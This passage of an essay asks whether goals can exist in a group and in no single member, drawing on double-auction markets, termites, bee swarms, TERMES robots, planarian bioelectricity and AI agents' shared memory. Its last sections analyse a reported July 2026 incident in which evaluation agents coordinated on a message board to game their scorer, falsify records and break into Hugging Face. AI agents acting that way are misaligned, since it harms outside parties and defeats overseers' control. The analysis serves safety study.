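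Some networks lack even the capacity figure that served as the shared computer's target. Low's model includes DropTail, a queue management method in which a link discards new data when its queue is full. The queue grows whenever data arrive faster than the link can send them on, so the link doesn't need a stored figure for its own capacity. To change the total at which traffic settles, an engineer has to install a faster or slower link. That changes the world rather than a representation of it, like reshaping the marble's bowl. The same mathematics can therefore describe both a system that represents a target for total use and one that doesn't.

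### Traders who choose at random

Senders and laboratories respond to prices, but in the late 1980s Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder found that markets could work well even when traders ignored past prices. As Sunder tells it, he was teaching a course on program trading and had 12 students trade on networked computers, six as buyers and six as sellers. Each seller was given private costs for the units they could sell, and each buyer private values for the units they could buy. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can make offers at any time. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices quickly settled in the low eighties.

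The students then wrote programs to trade for them. The programs' prices began near $100 and soon moved into the predicted range, but kept fluctuating more than the students' prices had. When the students asked for a program to compete against, Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of strategy. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer offered a random price between zero and its value. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory, did not learn and did not try to maximise their profits.

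Gode and Sunder measured a market's efficiency as the total profit its traders made, divided by the most they could have made. Suppose two buyers value a good at $100 and $60, and two sellers can supply it for $40 and $80. The best result is a single sale from the $40 seller to the $100 buyer, which produces $60 of profit. If the $100 buyer instead deals with the $80 seller, and the $60 buyer with the $40 seller, each sale produces $20. The total is then $40, so efficiency is 67%.

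The market of random traders was about 99% efficient, virtually the same as the students' market. Gode and Sunder thought there must be a bug and spent months looking for one. They then worked out a simple mathematical model in which efficiency never fell below about 80%, even with an unlimited number of traders who ought not to trade. Choo's *Asset Market Experiments* describes their 1993 study, which used five markets of 12 traders and compared people with random traders who had to avoid losses and random traders who didn't.

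The result is possible because the limits carry private information into the market. A buyer who values a good at $150 can bid anything up to that amount, so on average it outbids a buyer whose limit is $90 and tends to trade first. No trader needs to represent an efficient market. The prices don't seem to represent one either, because no trader reads them, and the trades would have happened in the same way if nobody had recorded the prices.

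Critics have questioned whether these traders have so few aims. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the rule against losses describes how the traders behave, whereas Gode and Sunder treated it as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A market can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it can't stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because it has no access to that value. The traders accept only trades that don't leave them worse off, and without this restriction the market isn't efficient. Sunder still regards the restriction as so weak that it is hard to distinguish from a budget constraint, but Gjerstad and Shachat seem to be right that it comes from the traders. The experiment therefore shows that a market can be efficient when its traders only avoid losses, which is less surprising than efficiency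 among traders with no aims at all.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge. They found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that learned from earlier bids and sales which offers others were likely to accept. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price can be well away from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric.

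Efficiency also depends on the details of the simulation. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops the assumption that traders can keep drawing new random offers. Without it, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient, and learning improves efficiency sharply. But none of these criticisms implies that the market contains a representation of the efficient outcome. A program that learns which bids will succeed has a better model of the other traders, and it uses that model for its own profit.

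### Prices that work like beliefs

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a bridge opens by June and costs 70 cents, traders usually read this as a 70% chance that the bridge will open on time. The price has the direction of fit of a belief. If someone buys enough contracts to push the price to 90 cents, the builders don't work faster, and anyone who knows the bridge is behind schedule can profit by selling.

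Like a belief, such a price can be wrong. Choo describes experiments by Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt on "information mirages". In these experiments, some traders might have inside information about whether an asset would do well. In some periods nobody had any, but prices moved as if somebody did, presumably because traders read meaning into one another's trades. The market then had something like a false belief, which was not based on anything the traders had observed about the asset.

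A price can also be more accurate than most of the people who trade at it. Brian Kluger and Steve Wyatt used the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, but many people think the chance is one half. In markets where six traders could buy and sell the right to switch, the price was close to the correct value when at least two of them understood the odds. A later comment that Choo quotes puts such groups at only about a quarter of the total. Some members of these groups held the correct belief themselves, so the price did not meet the no-member condition.

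The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government that would use these prices to help make decisions but not to set goals. Voters or their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare. Speculators would then bet on how high it would be with a proposed policy and how high it would be without it. The government would adopt the policy if the prices implied that welfare would be higher with it. Trades conditional on the option the government didn't choose would be void.

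Suppose the market forecasts a welfare score of 62 with a new railway and 58 without it, so the government builds the railway. If voters then change the measure to give more weight to quiet countryside, the forecasts for a second, similar railway might be 51 with it and 55 without it, and the government would reject it. Changing the measure changes the government's goal. Pushing up a forecast might get a bad policy adopted by misleading the government about how to reach its goal, but it wouldn't change the goal.

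The measure therefore looks like a goal representation, and the prices look like beliefs about means. Hanson's proposal doesn't naturally satisfy the no-member condition, since the people who define the measure represent it and speculators have to know what they are betting on. One could come closer to satisfying it by splitting the measure into parts, with different people setting the weight of each part and trading contracts on it. A program could then add up the results, and perhaps nobody would know the whole measure, but the program's formula would represent the goal, rather than any price.

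### When the traders are AI agents

Suppose language-model agents replace the two laboratories and buy the computer's time for their own tasks. If each agent takes the price as given, the results are the same as before. But an agent that understands how the price responds to demand can do better by understating how much it values the time. If agent B behaves as though its hours were worth only log y, the price falls to about 0.17 and each agent gets six hours. B loses two hours but pays 1 instead of 2. Its value minus its payment rises from 2.16 to 2.58.

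The total value of the computer's time falls from 5.55 to 5.38, and the owner's income falls too. The market doesn't correct this, because demand is still 12 hours and so the rule doesn't change the price. A system that pursued the greatest total value would need some way to respond to the loss, but this one responds only to whether hours are unused or oversubscribed. Sunder notes that Leonid Hurwicz had identified the general problem by 1972, when he showed that people can gain by misrepresenting their demand.

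Agents that learn can find such opportunities without anyone explaining the rule. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to look for better strategies in markets of simple zero-intelligence traders, and found profitable ones. A market that is efficient with simple traders may therefore not stay efficient once some of them learn. Prices can also stay high without any shared target, as they did with Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing programs, so a steady price among AI agents is weak evidence that anyone is aiming for it.

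A capable agent might also work out what the whole group will do. Suppose agent A knows that its own weight is 1 and knows the general form of agent B's values. If A can also see the price of 0.25 and the capacity of 12 hours, it can multiply them to find that the weights add up to 3. B's weight must then be 2, so B will get eight hours. With three or more agents, the same calculation gives only the sum of the others' weights, so A could predict its own share but not how the others would divide the rest. Even with two agents, A's knowledge of the division (4, 8) would be a forecast, and would become a goal only if A started working to bring that division about, for instance by buying less when B's share fell short.

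## Physical traces and stored patterns in insects, cells and robots

A half-built nest, like a price, lies outside the individuals that respond to it. Termites, climbing robots and the cells of a flatworm can all produce a definite structure without a leader. The finished structure might be represented in each builder, in what they have built so far, in some state of the whole group, or not at all.

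### One mud ball after another

In 1959, the French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy", from the Greek for "mark" and "work", to explain how termites build. In stigmergy, the trace that one action leaves in the surroundings prompts the next action, by the same individual or another. Programs can also coordinate this way, as when AI agents respond to changes in shared files.

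Termites start building by dropping balls of moist soil more or less at random. A termite is more likely to drop its ball where others already have, so heaps that happen to grow larger early on attract more soil and become pillars. If two pillars are close together, the termites add more soil to the sides that face each other, and the pillars lean inwards until they meet in an arch. Grassé thought that a scent in the soil attracted the builders. Biologists still dispute how much depends on scent and how much on the shape or dampness of the surface, but in all these accounts a termite responds to the soil in front of it.

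No termite has to represent an arch at any stage. The unfinished arch doesn't represent the finished one either, although it prompts the work that completes it. If someone knocked down one of the pillars, the termites would keep adding soil to whatever was left, and nothing would lead them to rebuild that arch in particular.

A wasp that builds alone gives clearer evidence, because an experimenter can interfere with each step. In the 1970s, Andrew Smith studied an Australian wasp that covers the entrance to its burrow with a mud funnel, building a straight stem, then a curve, then a wide bell. When Smith piled soil around an unfinished stem, the wasp kept adding mud until the usual length stood above the ground. But when he made a hole in the top of a finished funnel, the wasp built a second funnel over the hole, although a small patch would have restored the first. The hole apparently looked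 enough like a burrow entrance to start the whole sequence again.

The wasp may have some standard for the length of the stem, but it doesn't seem to check the whole funnel against a stored pattern. A builder guided only by physical traces will repeat a step whenever its surroundings resemble the ones that normally prompt it. A builder that checks its work against a stored pattern can stop when the two match, and start again if someone damages the structure.

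### How a swarm chooses a home

In a honeybee swarm, some members do represent where the group is going. When a colony divides, the old queen and about ten thousand workers leave the hive and hang from a branch, while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow to live in. A scout that finds one inspects it, then returns to the swarm and performs a dance that indicates the hollow's direction and distance. The scout repeats the dance more often for a better hollow. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the hollow themselves and may then dance for it too.

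Each scout dances less after each trip and eventually stops, so support for a poor site tends to die out, while a good site attracts new scouts faster than it loses them. No scout has to visit two sites and compare them. Once some 20 or 30 scouts are at one site together, they return to the swarm and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles before the swarm takes off.

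In 2004, Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher reported a test of whether this quorum, rather than agreement among the dancers, sets off the preparations for flight. They offered swarms either one good nest box or five close together. With five boxes, the dances still pointed to the same place, but the scouts spread out among the boxes, so a quorum took longer to form at any one of them. Piping and take-off also came later.

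The quorum therefore triggers the swarm's departure. If the bees required 50 scouts instead of 20, the swarm would leave later and might choose more carefully, but the higher number wouldn't specify a different hollow. Scouts that have visited the chosen hollow remember its location and lead the rest of the swarm there. Honeybees are thus a good example of a group that compares options without any member making the comparison, but some members do represent the destination.

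### Robots that carry the plan

*Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes TERMES, a system in which a user specifies a finished structure and a program generates rules for building it. Werfel and colleagues demonstrated the system with three small climbing robots that had only their own sensors and coordinated through the structure they were building.

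*Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2011) describes a program, called a compiler, that plans a route for robots building a structure out of blocks. The user marks which positions in a three-dimensional grid should contain a block. The compiler then looks for a route that begins and ends at the edge of the structure and visits every site once. Neighbouring sites on the route can't differ by more than one block in height, because a robot can climb only one block at a time. The route also has to avoid places where a robot would need to squeeze a block between two others or carry it through a narrow gap. If the compiler finds a route, it produces a "structpath", which is the route plus the desired height at every site. All the robots follow the same structpath.

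A robot fetches a block, climbs onto the structure at a marker block and follows the route. It can add its block to a site just after moving on to the next one, under these conditions:

- The plan calls for another block at the site.
- The next site is at the same level.
- The robot stepped down to reach the site, or the previous site is at the same level and already complete.

Suppose the user wants a row of three stacks with heights of one, two and one. The marker block is already at site 1.

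| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first robot | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the second robot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the third robot | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The second robot can't add its block to site 2, because site 3 is still lower. If it did, the drop from site 2 to site 3 would be two blocks, and no robot could climb down. So it fills site 3, and the third robot can then complete site 2. Werfel and colleagues prove that these rules always complete a structure for which the compiler has found such a route.

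The robots don't need to communicate directly. The Wyss Institute's *robotic construction crew needs no foreman* adds that each one works without information about which others are working, and that the robots can recover from unexpected changes to the structure. Rosen, in *Termite-inspired robots build structures without central command*, contrasts their simple instructions with a detailed plan of action. Every robot does carry a detailed description of the finished structure, though no plan assigns each block to a particular robot.

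The list of desired heights meets the four conditions for a goal representation. It stands for a definite structure, which may not exist yet, and the gap between desired and actual heights controls where the robots add blocks. The robots would build a flat row if the middle figure were changed from two to one in all of them. Changing it in only one robot would make no difference, because the others would still add the second block. The no-member condition fails because every robot has a copy of the plan.

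However, the robots are not very resourceful. If someone changed the middle figure to three, the robots would build the second block and then stop making progress, because the sites on either side would be too low. A temporary staircase would solve the problem. Werfel and colleagues provide rules for building and removing staircases, but the user has to specify where each one goes. Under the basic rules, the robots also can't remove blocks, so they would leave any extra block a visitor added.

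TERMES combines a trace with a stored pattern, whereas termites seem to need only the trace. A TERMES robot can see from the unfinished structure what the others have done, and the stored list of heights determines what is still missing.

### A worm with two heads

Planarian flatworms may be the best biological candidate for a target that no member represents. A small piece of a worm can regrow the rest of the body. According to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, researchers have tried almost every conceivable cut, and most lead to a complete worm. Cutting a worm in half across the middle means that cells that were next to each other have to build different parts, a tail on the front half and a head on the back half.

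Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University has proposed that electrical patterns help determine what grows at each end. Every cell maintains a voltage between its inside and outside. Channels called gap junctions let charged particles pass between neighbouring cells, so cells can affect one another's voltages.

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms, then disrupted this network in the trunks for the first three days with octanol, which blocks gap junctions. The trunks continued to regrow in plain water, and the researchers examined them after 21 days. They later cut the worms again under various conditions.

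| Worms cut | Liquid after the cut | Number of worms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worms | Octanol, then water | 593 | 25% two heads, 72% one head |
| Two-headed worms | Water | 100 | 100% two heads |
| Treated worms with one head | Water | 155 | 23% two heads, 77% one head |
| Treated worms with one head | Octanol again, then water | 439 | 24.5% two heads, 75% one head |

The remaining few per cent of the first group had no eyes and no clear front or back. The octanol leaves the tissue within about a day, yet the two-headed worms kept regrowing two heads over months of repeated cuts. Each cut removed both heads, so something in the trunk must have preserved the change. Durant and colleagues say the treatment doesn't cause mutations, which means worms with the same genome had developed different bodies.

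The octanol-treated worms that had regrown one head resembled ordinary worms in their tissues, the distribution of their dividing cells and the activity of several genes that mark heads and tails. A voltage-sensitive dye revealed a difference. In an ordinary worm, the voltage across the cells' membranes is weaker at the head end than at the tail. The treated worms that went on to grow two heads also had a region of weaker voltage at the tail. The dye showed only the outermost layers of cells, and Durant and colleagues don't rule out a difference in genes that nobody has yet identified.

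They then tried to reverse the change with a drug that strengthens the voltage. They cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with this drug, and 34% regrew with one head. All the worms in a comparison group of the same size regrew two heads. Among treated one-headed worms, the drug also reduced the share that grew a second head to 1%. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that the same drug can prevent ordinary pieces from growing any head, so it might only have suppressed the second one. But the restored worms still grew one head after at least four more rounds of cutting, which suggests that the drug made a lasting change.

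### A trigger or a target?

Levin interprets these results much as the representation criterion requires. In *Darwin’s agential materials*, he writes that the same cells can contain different "representations" of the body they are to build. *Bioelectric networks* compares the change to resetting a circuit so that it reads "2" instead of "1". *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* calls the body a worm regrows to a "set point", an engineering term for a value such as a thermostat's setting.

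The worm passes a version of the editing test. Changing the voltages changes which body it regrows, the change lasts, and researchers can reverse it in some worms. If the pattern represents a two-headed body, it probably also meets the strictest reading of the no-member condition, because a single cell has only its own voltage and whatever passes between it and its neighbours. Every cell has a copy of the genome, but the genome is the same in one-headed and two-headed worms. According to Tufts University, DNA stores protein sequences, while groups of cells can store a body pattern in their voltages.

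But a change in voltage might select a head whose building instructions are stored elsewhere, just as a jukebox button selects a song without containing the melody. Physics Today's *bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* explains an experiment with frogs this way. An artificial change in voltage led tadpoles to regrow lost legs with muscles, nerves and toes, though the change contained no information about these parts. The Levin Lab itself describes its aim as learning to use "low-complexity triggers (morphogenetic subroutine calls)".

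A thermostat's dial doesn't contain instructions for heating a room either, so lack of detail doesn't make something a mere trigger. The jukebox button is a mere trigger because nothing in the jukebox compares the song with the button, whereas a thermostat keeps comparing the room's temperature with the setting. The voltage pattern would represent a goal if the worm used it to detect that something was missing and to stop growing when its body was complete.

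The treated worms with one head are evidence against this. Despite their altered voltages, they kept an ordinary tail for as long as eight weeks and grew a second head only if cut. The checking might happen only after an injury, but *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* notes that planarians also remodel themselves without injury, shrinking in proportion when they starve and growing back when they feed. Durant and colleagues starved their worms throughout the experiment, so the worms were presumably remodelling themselves, yet their bodies still didn't change to match the supposed two-headed target.

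It is also unclear what their altered pattern would represent. About a quarter of these worms grew two heads after each cut and the rest grew one. The result was not a fixed property of the worm, since different pieces of the same worm could turn out differently. Durant and colleagues suggest that a signal normally travels from the front of the worm to the back to ensure that a tail grows there. In the treated worms, the unusual voltage in the tail blocks this signal, and the processes that build heads and tails compete at random. On this explanation, the treated one-headed worms have lost the signal that ensures a normal body rather than stored a plan for two heads. The worms that already had two heads are a better candidate for storing such a plan, since they regrew both every time.

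Other animals seem to store more detail. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin describes deer whose antlers are injured one year, fall off, and later grow back with an extra point where the injury was. Something must preserve the location for months. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* reports that restoring the normal voltage pattern in animal embryos can correct brain defects caused by alcohol, nicotine or a faulty gene. This pattern marks boundaries between regions of the future brain, so it does more than trigger growth. But it can guide growth without anything ever comparing the finished brain with it.

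In another flatworm species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, blocking gap junctions produced heads shaped like those of other flatworm species, so the outcomes aren't limited to one head or two. Selecting among several shapes takes more than an on-off switch, though a switch with more positions would be enough. *Bioelectric memory* models how a single cell could remain at either of two voltages and so store a choice between two alternatives. Many such cells together could store a detailed pattern, as black and white dots can form a picture.

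*The Role of Bioelectrical Patterns in Regulative Morphogenesis* (2024), by Hansali and colleagues, uses simulated organisms to compare patterns that encode a body directly, patterns that encode it indirectly, and binary triggers. The researchers let organisms evolve with each kind and then disrupted their voltages. According to the summary in *AI-driven control of bioelectric signalling for real-time topological reorganization of cells* (2025), organisms with a direct pattern reliably reached the target shape even after a reset. Those with an indirect pattern coped with partial disruption but struggled after a complete reset. Those with a binary trigger depended on precise timing and failed when conditions changed. The simulation can't show which kind a real flatworm has.

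Voltage may not be the main carrier. *An insight into planarian regeneration* identifies Wnt signalling, a system of chemical signals between cells, as the key regulator of which end becomes the head. Silencing one gene in that system makes planarians grow heads at any wound. *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals* (Durant, Bischof and colleagues, 2019) notes that a network of genes begins to distinguish front wounds from back wounds within six hours of a cut, and looks for earlier events that could trigger this. In 2017, Durant and colleagues argued that existing Wnt models couldn't explain why the two-headed form persisted. The biologist Johannes Jaeger thinks Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields, according to Footnotes2Plato's *some philosophical implications of michael levins new paradigm biology* (2024).

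If both voltages and genes can change the number of heads, a successful edit to one of them doesn't show that it alone stores the target. The two might store it together, just as two sailors can each know one coordinate of a destination.

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, object to Levin's use of a single notion of goal-directedness for cells and whole animals. They reserve a fuller kind of agency for systems that can model what would happen if they acted differently, and they doubt that cells forming an organ have it. Their objection counts against treating the worm's cells as a group that works out new ways to reach its goal. It doesn't rule out a simple goal representation, since a thermostat has one without predicting anything.

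An experimenter could test for a stored target by disturbing a two-headed worm while it was still regrowing, either by making the second head start to form in the wrong place or by grafting on a third. A worm that checked its body against a stored pattern should correct the mistake. If the pattern only triggered growth, the worm might finish both heads and leave the mistake alone, as the TERMES robots would leave an extra block.

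## Shared memories of AI agents

A shared memory is a store of information that several agents write to and read from. It can contain sentences, so one agent can write down an outcome for the others to bring about. It is therefore an obvious place to look for the group's goal, although an entry that describes an outcome may only repeat what every agent already wants, or the agents may never read it.

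### Knowing who knows what

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people who spend a lot of time together can develop a transactive memory, dividing up what they remember so that together they can recall things that neither could alone. In 1991, Wegner and his colleagues asked pairs of people to remember a list of items from several categories. Some pairs were couples and others were strangers. The experimenters told half of each kind which categories each person should concentrate on. Huebner, in *Transactive Memory Reconstructed*, gives the average number of items that each kind of pair remembered:

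| | No guidance | Told which categories to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Couples did best without guidance, and the two partners' memories overlapped little. Guidance helped the strangers but made the couples do worse than anyone else. Wegner's explanation is that the couples already had an unspoken division of labour, and the experimenters' categories interfered with it.

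On this account, each partner has a mental directory of where to find information, which can be out of date. Someone who has lost a partner may still feel that an answer is available, which Huebner compares to the error message a browser shows when a web page no longer exists.

Huebner defends a limited version of Wegner's idea. He thinks that when people reconstruct a shared experience together, the resulting memory is sometimes spread across several of them. He doubts Wegner's later claim that the internet extends people's memory in this way. Wegner and two colleagues had found that people are less likely to memorise something if they expect to be able to look it up. But people rely on their surroundings all the time without those surroundings becoming part of their memory. Huebner borrows an example from the philosopher John Haugeland, who pointed out that it would be silly to keep track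 of which shelf everything in the refrigerator is on, because one can just look.

The couples' memories meet the no-member condition on its weakest reading, because neither partner remembers everything the two can recall together. However, the memories are of a list the experimenters showed them, not of an outcome the couples are trying to bring about.

### Blackboards and memory files

In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech, around a shared store called a blackboard. Separate modules handled units such as syllables, words and phrases. Each module read the entries it could use and added its own hypotheses. If one module added "ship" and "chip" as alternatives for the same sound, another could use the neighbouring words to choose between them. A scheduler selected which module would run next.

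These hypotheses are like beliefs because they are meant to match what the speaker said. In the 1980s, Barbara Hayes-Roth proposed adding a second blackboard where a system would record its decisions about what to work on. Some entries on this blackboard could therefore state what the system was trying to do.

Language-model agents, by contrast, need a store because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and may start each session with no memory of the last. Developers let agents save notes in files or a database. Later, an agent opens a file, or a search program picks out the entries that seem most relevant to the current task and adds them to the model's input. An entry has no effect unless an agent opens it or a search selects it, even if it contains a clearly stated goal.

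Suppose several agents are repairing the search function on a library's website. Their shared file might contain three entries:

- **A record of what happened:** "Searches for names with accents fail."
- **An instruction for a next step:** "Run the tests before changing the index."
- **A description of an outcome:** "Readers can find any author, however they type the name."

If the record is false, the next test can correct it. Changing the instruction changes what an agent does next, but the agents may still be working towards the same result. Only the description of an outcome is a candidate goal representation. If someone changed "any author" to "any title" and the agents began looking for ways to achieve the new outcome, the entry would pass the editing test. An entry such as "Find out why accents cause errors" is both an instruction and a description of a result that an agent could pursue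 in several ways.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another in a shared store. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

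In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a copy of this message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report in the same month.

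Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out what the flags should be without exploiting the flaws. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way around the check they expected, when they could have submitted their flags and passed.

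This is hard to explain unless something represented the check, because the check couldn't have drawn the agents towards it the way a lamp draws a light-seeking machine. The representation is easy to find, since the agents described the check in their own reasoning and messages on the board described the scorer as strict.

Wijk and colleagues used simple text patterns to sort what the agents posted between 7 and 13 July:

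| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and orders to stop | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Results and logs are mostly records, and the coordination messages are mostly instructions. No category is specifically for descriptions of an outcome, so the counts can't show how often posts on the board included a goal. The post that most changed what its readers did, by the investigators' measure, was a bundle of code, which is a means rather than an end.

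Some assignments did describe outcomes. The agents' test environments occasionally restarted without warning, and the agents hoped to make use of these restarts. One agent asked another to find either a harmless way to cause a restart or evidence of when the next would come. The second agent made little progress, but it pursued the outcome it had received through the board, trying many approaches and switching when one failed.

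Agents didn't read everything on the board. The first personal mailbox that Wijk and colleagues found never received a message. A few hours later, another agent had trouble because the main list had grown too long, so it created an inbox and told others to leave their replies there. Other agents then adopted the idea.

### Wiped, forgotten and false entries

Several events in the incident show what happened when the store or its readers changed, though nobody designed it as an experiment. Agents had used an earlier message board until 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the system it was on and erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and new agents had begun leaving messages by the next day. They can't have got the idea from the erased messages. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes used improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced this behaviour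 in the model behind most of the attack.

In other cases, an agent lost memories when a restart returned it to an earlier state, but everything it had posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages that it didn't remember writing. The board could therefore preserve information that the author had lost, though other agents might have read it in the meantime.

Some entries were false. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off a response it hadn't intended. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, and 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Another agent predicted a third wave of restarts from the interval between two earlier ones. It persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but the restarts didn't come when it had said they would.

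What the agents read on the board influenced them, but it did not change what they were ultimately trying to achieve. The message under the wrong name worked as an instruction, and the prediction was a belief that turned out to be wrong. To test whether the board represents a goal, an experiment would have to change an entry that describes the intended outcome itself.

A week later, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain access to the same system. OpenAI says the later stages of this model's training were different. The store had therefore passed a means of access from one model's agents to another's, but OpenAI doesn't report that the new agents took on the earlier group's aim.

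### The same aim in every agent

The simplest explanation of the attack is that each agent already wanted the same thing, because of its task and its training. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
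| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, since an agent could study an earlier attempt to learn either how to solve the task or how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the classifications in detail. Whichever motive mattered more, nearly all the agents had a reason to attack that came from their own task.

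The agents' aim differed from the one OpenAI had set them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Training may help explain the difference. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it couldn't see. It found a way to see the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training that contributed to the incident. If training had taught every agent to seek a passing score by any available means, they could have shared that aim before any of them read the board.

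Agents also came up with the same ideas independently. Some had started a message board about five hours before another agent, who didn't know about it, founded the main one. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify parts of their own records before a method for doing so spread among the agents.

Wanting to pass their own tasks doesn't explain everything the agents did, though. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others information. One of them reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Many of these agents thought they couldn't pass anyway, because they had already seen the flag. One agent decided to end its run early with a large budget left and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The agent that first proposed one of these experiments decided against running its own version because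 of the risk to its task.

A defender of the first explanation can add that training had also given every agent a tendency to help its peers. OpenAI trained the main model to collaborate, which independently supports this addition. Such support is needed because one could otherwise explain any behaviour by adding another tendency after the event.

### Aims that spread through the board

The second explanation is that some agents wrote down an aim and others adopted it. The timing of the attack supports this. The founder of the board started the search by asking for help with access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. Two days later, on 11 July, an agent on the board confirmed that it could read data from Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved before that confirmation, and over 90% were involved within hours of it.

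A few agents had much more influence than the rest. On 9 July, the founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and passed on its notes. This successor then divided the work into projects and gave hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it.

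Some agents also cited the others' behaviour as a reason to join. One recognised that the attack went beyond its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI says messages between agents were among the causes of the incident and made models "deviate from their goal".

There is therefore fairly strong evidence that breaking into Hugging Face spread as an aim among the agents. But it was an intermediate aim, and the agents don't seem to have got their final goal from the board. The successor, for example, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent to look found no connection, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

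The first two explanations can therefore both be true, one for the final aim and the other for the intermediate aim. In either case, the agents that pursued an aim also represented it, so the no-member condition fails.

### An aim that no agent had

The third explanation is that the board held an aim that no agent had. Wijk and colleagues had unusually good material for testing this, because the agents in their transcripts wrote, by their estimate, well over 95% of the messages on the board. An investigator could look for an outcome that the messages described and that steered the agents, but that appeared in none of the agents' reasoning.

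Wijk and colleagues report no case of an aim that existed only on the board, but this wasn't among the 12 kinds of behaviour they searched the transcripts for, which included deception, teamwork and helping peers. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that about 5% of the participants had also used, and Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents' summaries may exaggerate how well the participants coordinated. The lack of a reported case is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

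At least one member represented, in outline, the whole programme of research into deceiving the scorer, even though the programme involved far more work than most agents took part in. The successor had considered all three of the programme's main approaches: replacing the target programs, tampering with records and interfering with the scoring.

Another possible collective goal is greater access to computers and data, since the group's access grew far beyond what any one task required. Some agents wanted this, as 66 of the 100 showed a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. But the group's access could also have grown through convergence, without any agent pursuing that growth as a goal. If each agent looks for something useful and posts whatever it finds, the group's access will grow, just as Schelling's board becomes more divided than any piece requires.

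As with the warehouse file, an aim written in words could belong to the board alone only if no agent read all of it, or while nobody was reading it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Their messages stayed on the board, but activity fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators may not have been the only reason, because the attack had also produced little of use by then. But an unread description of an outcome can't guide anything, though it might guide a later reader.

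### Copies of one model

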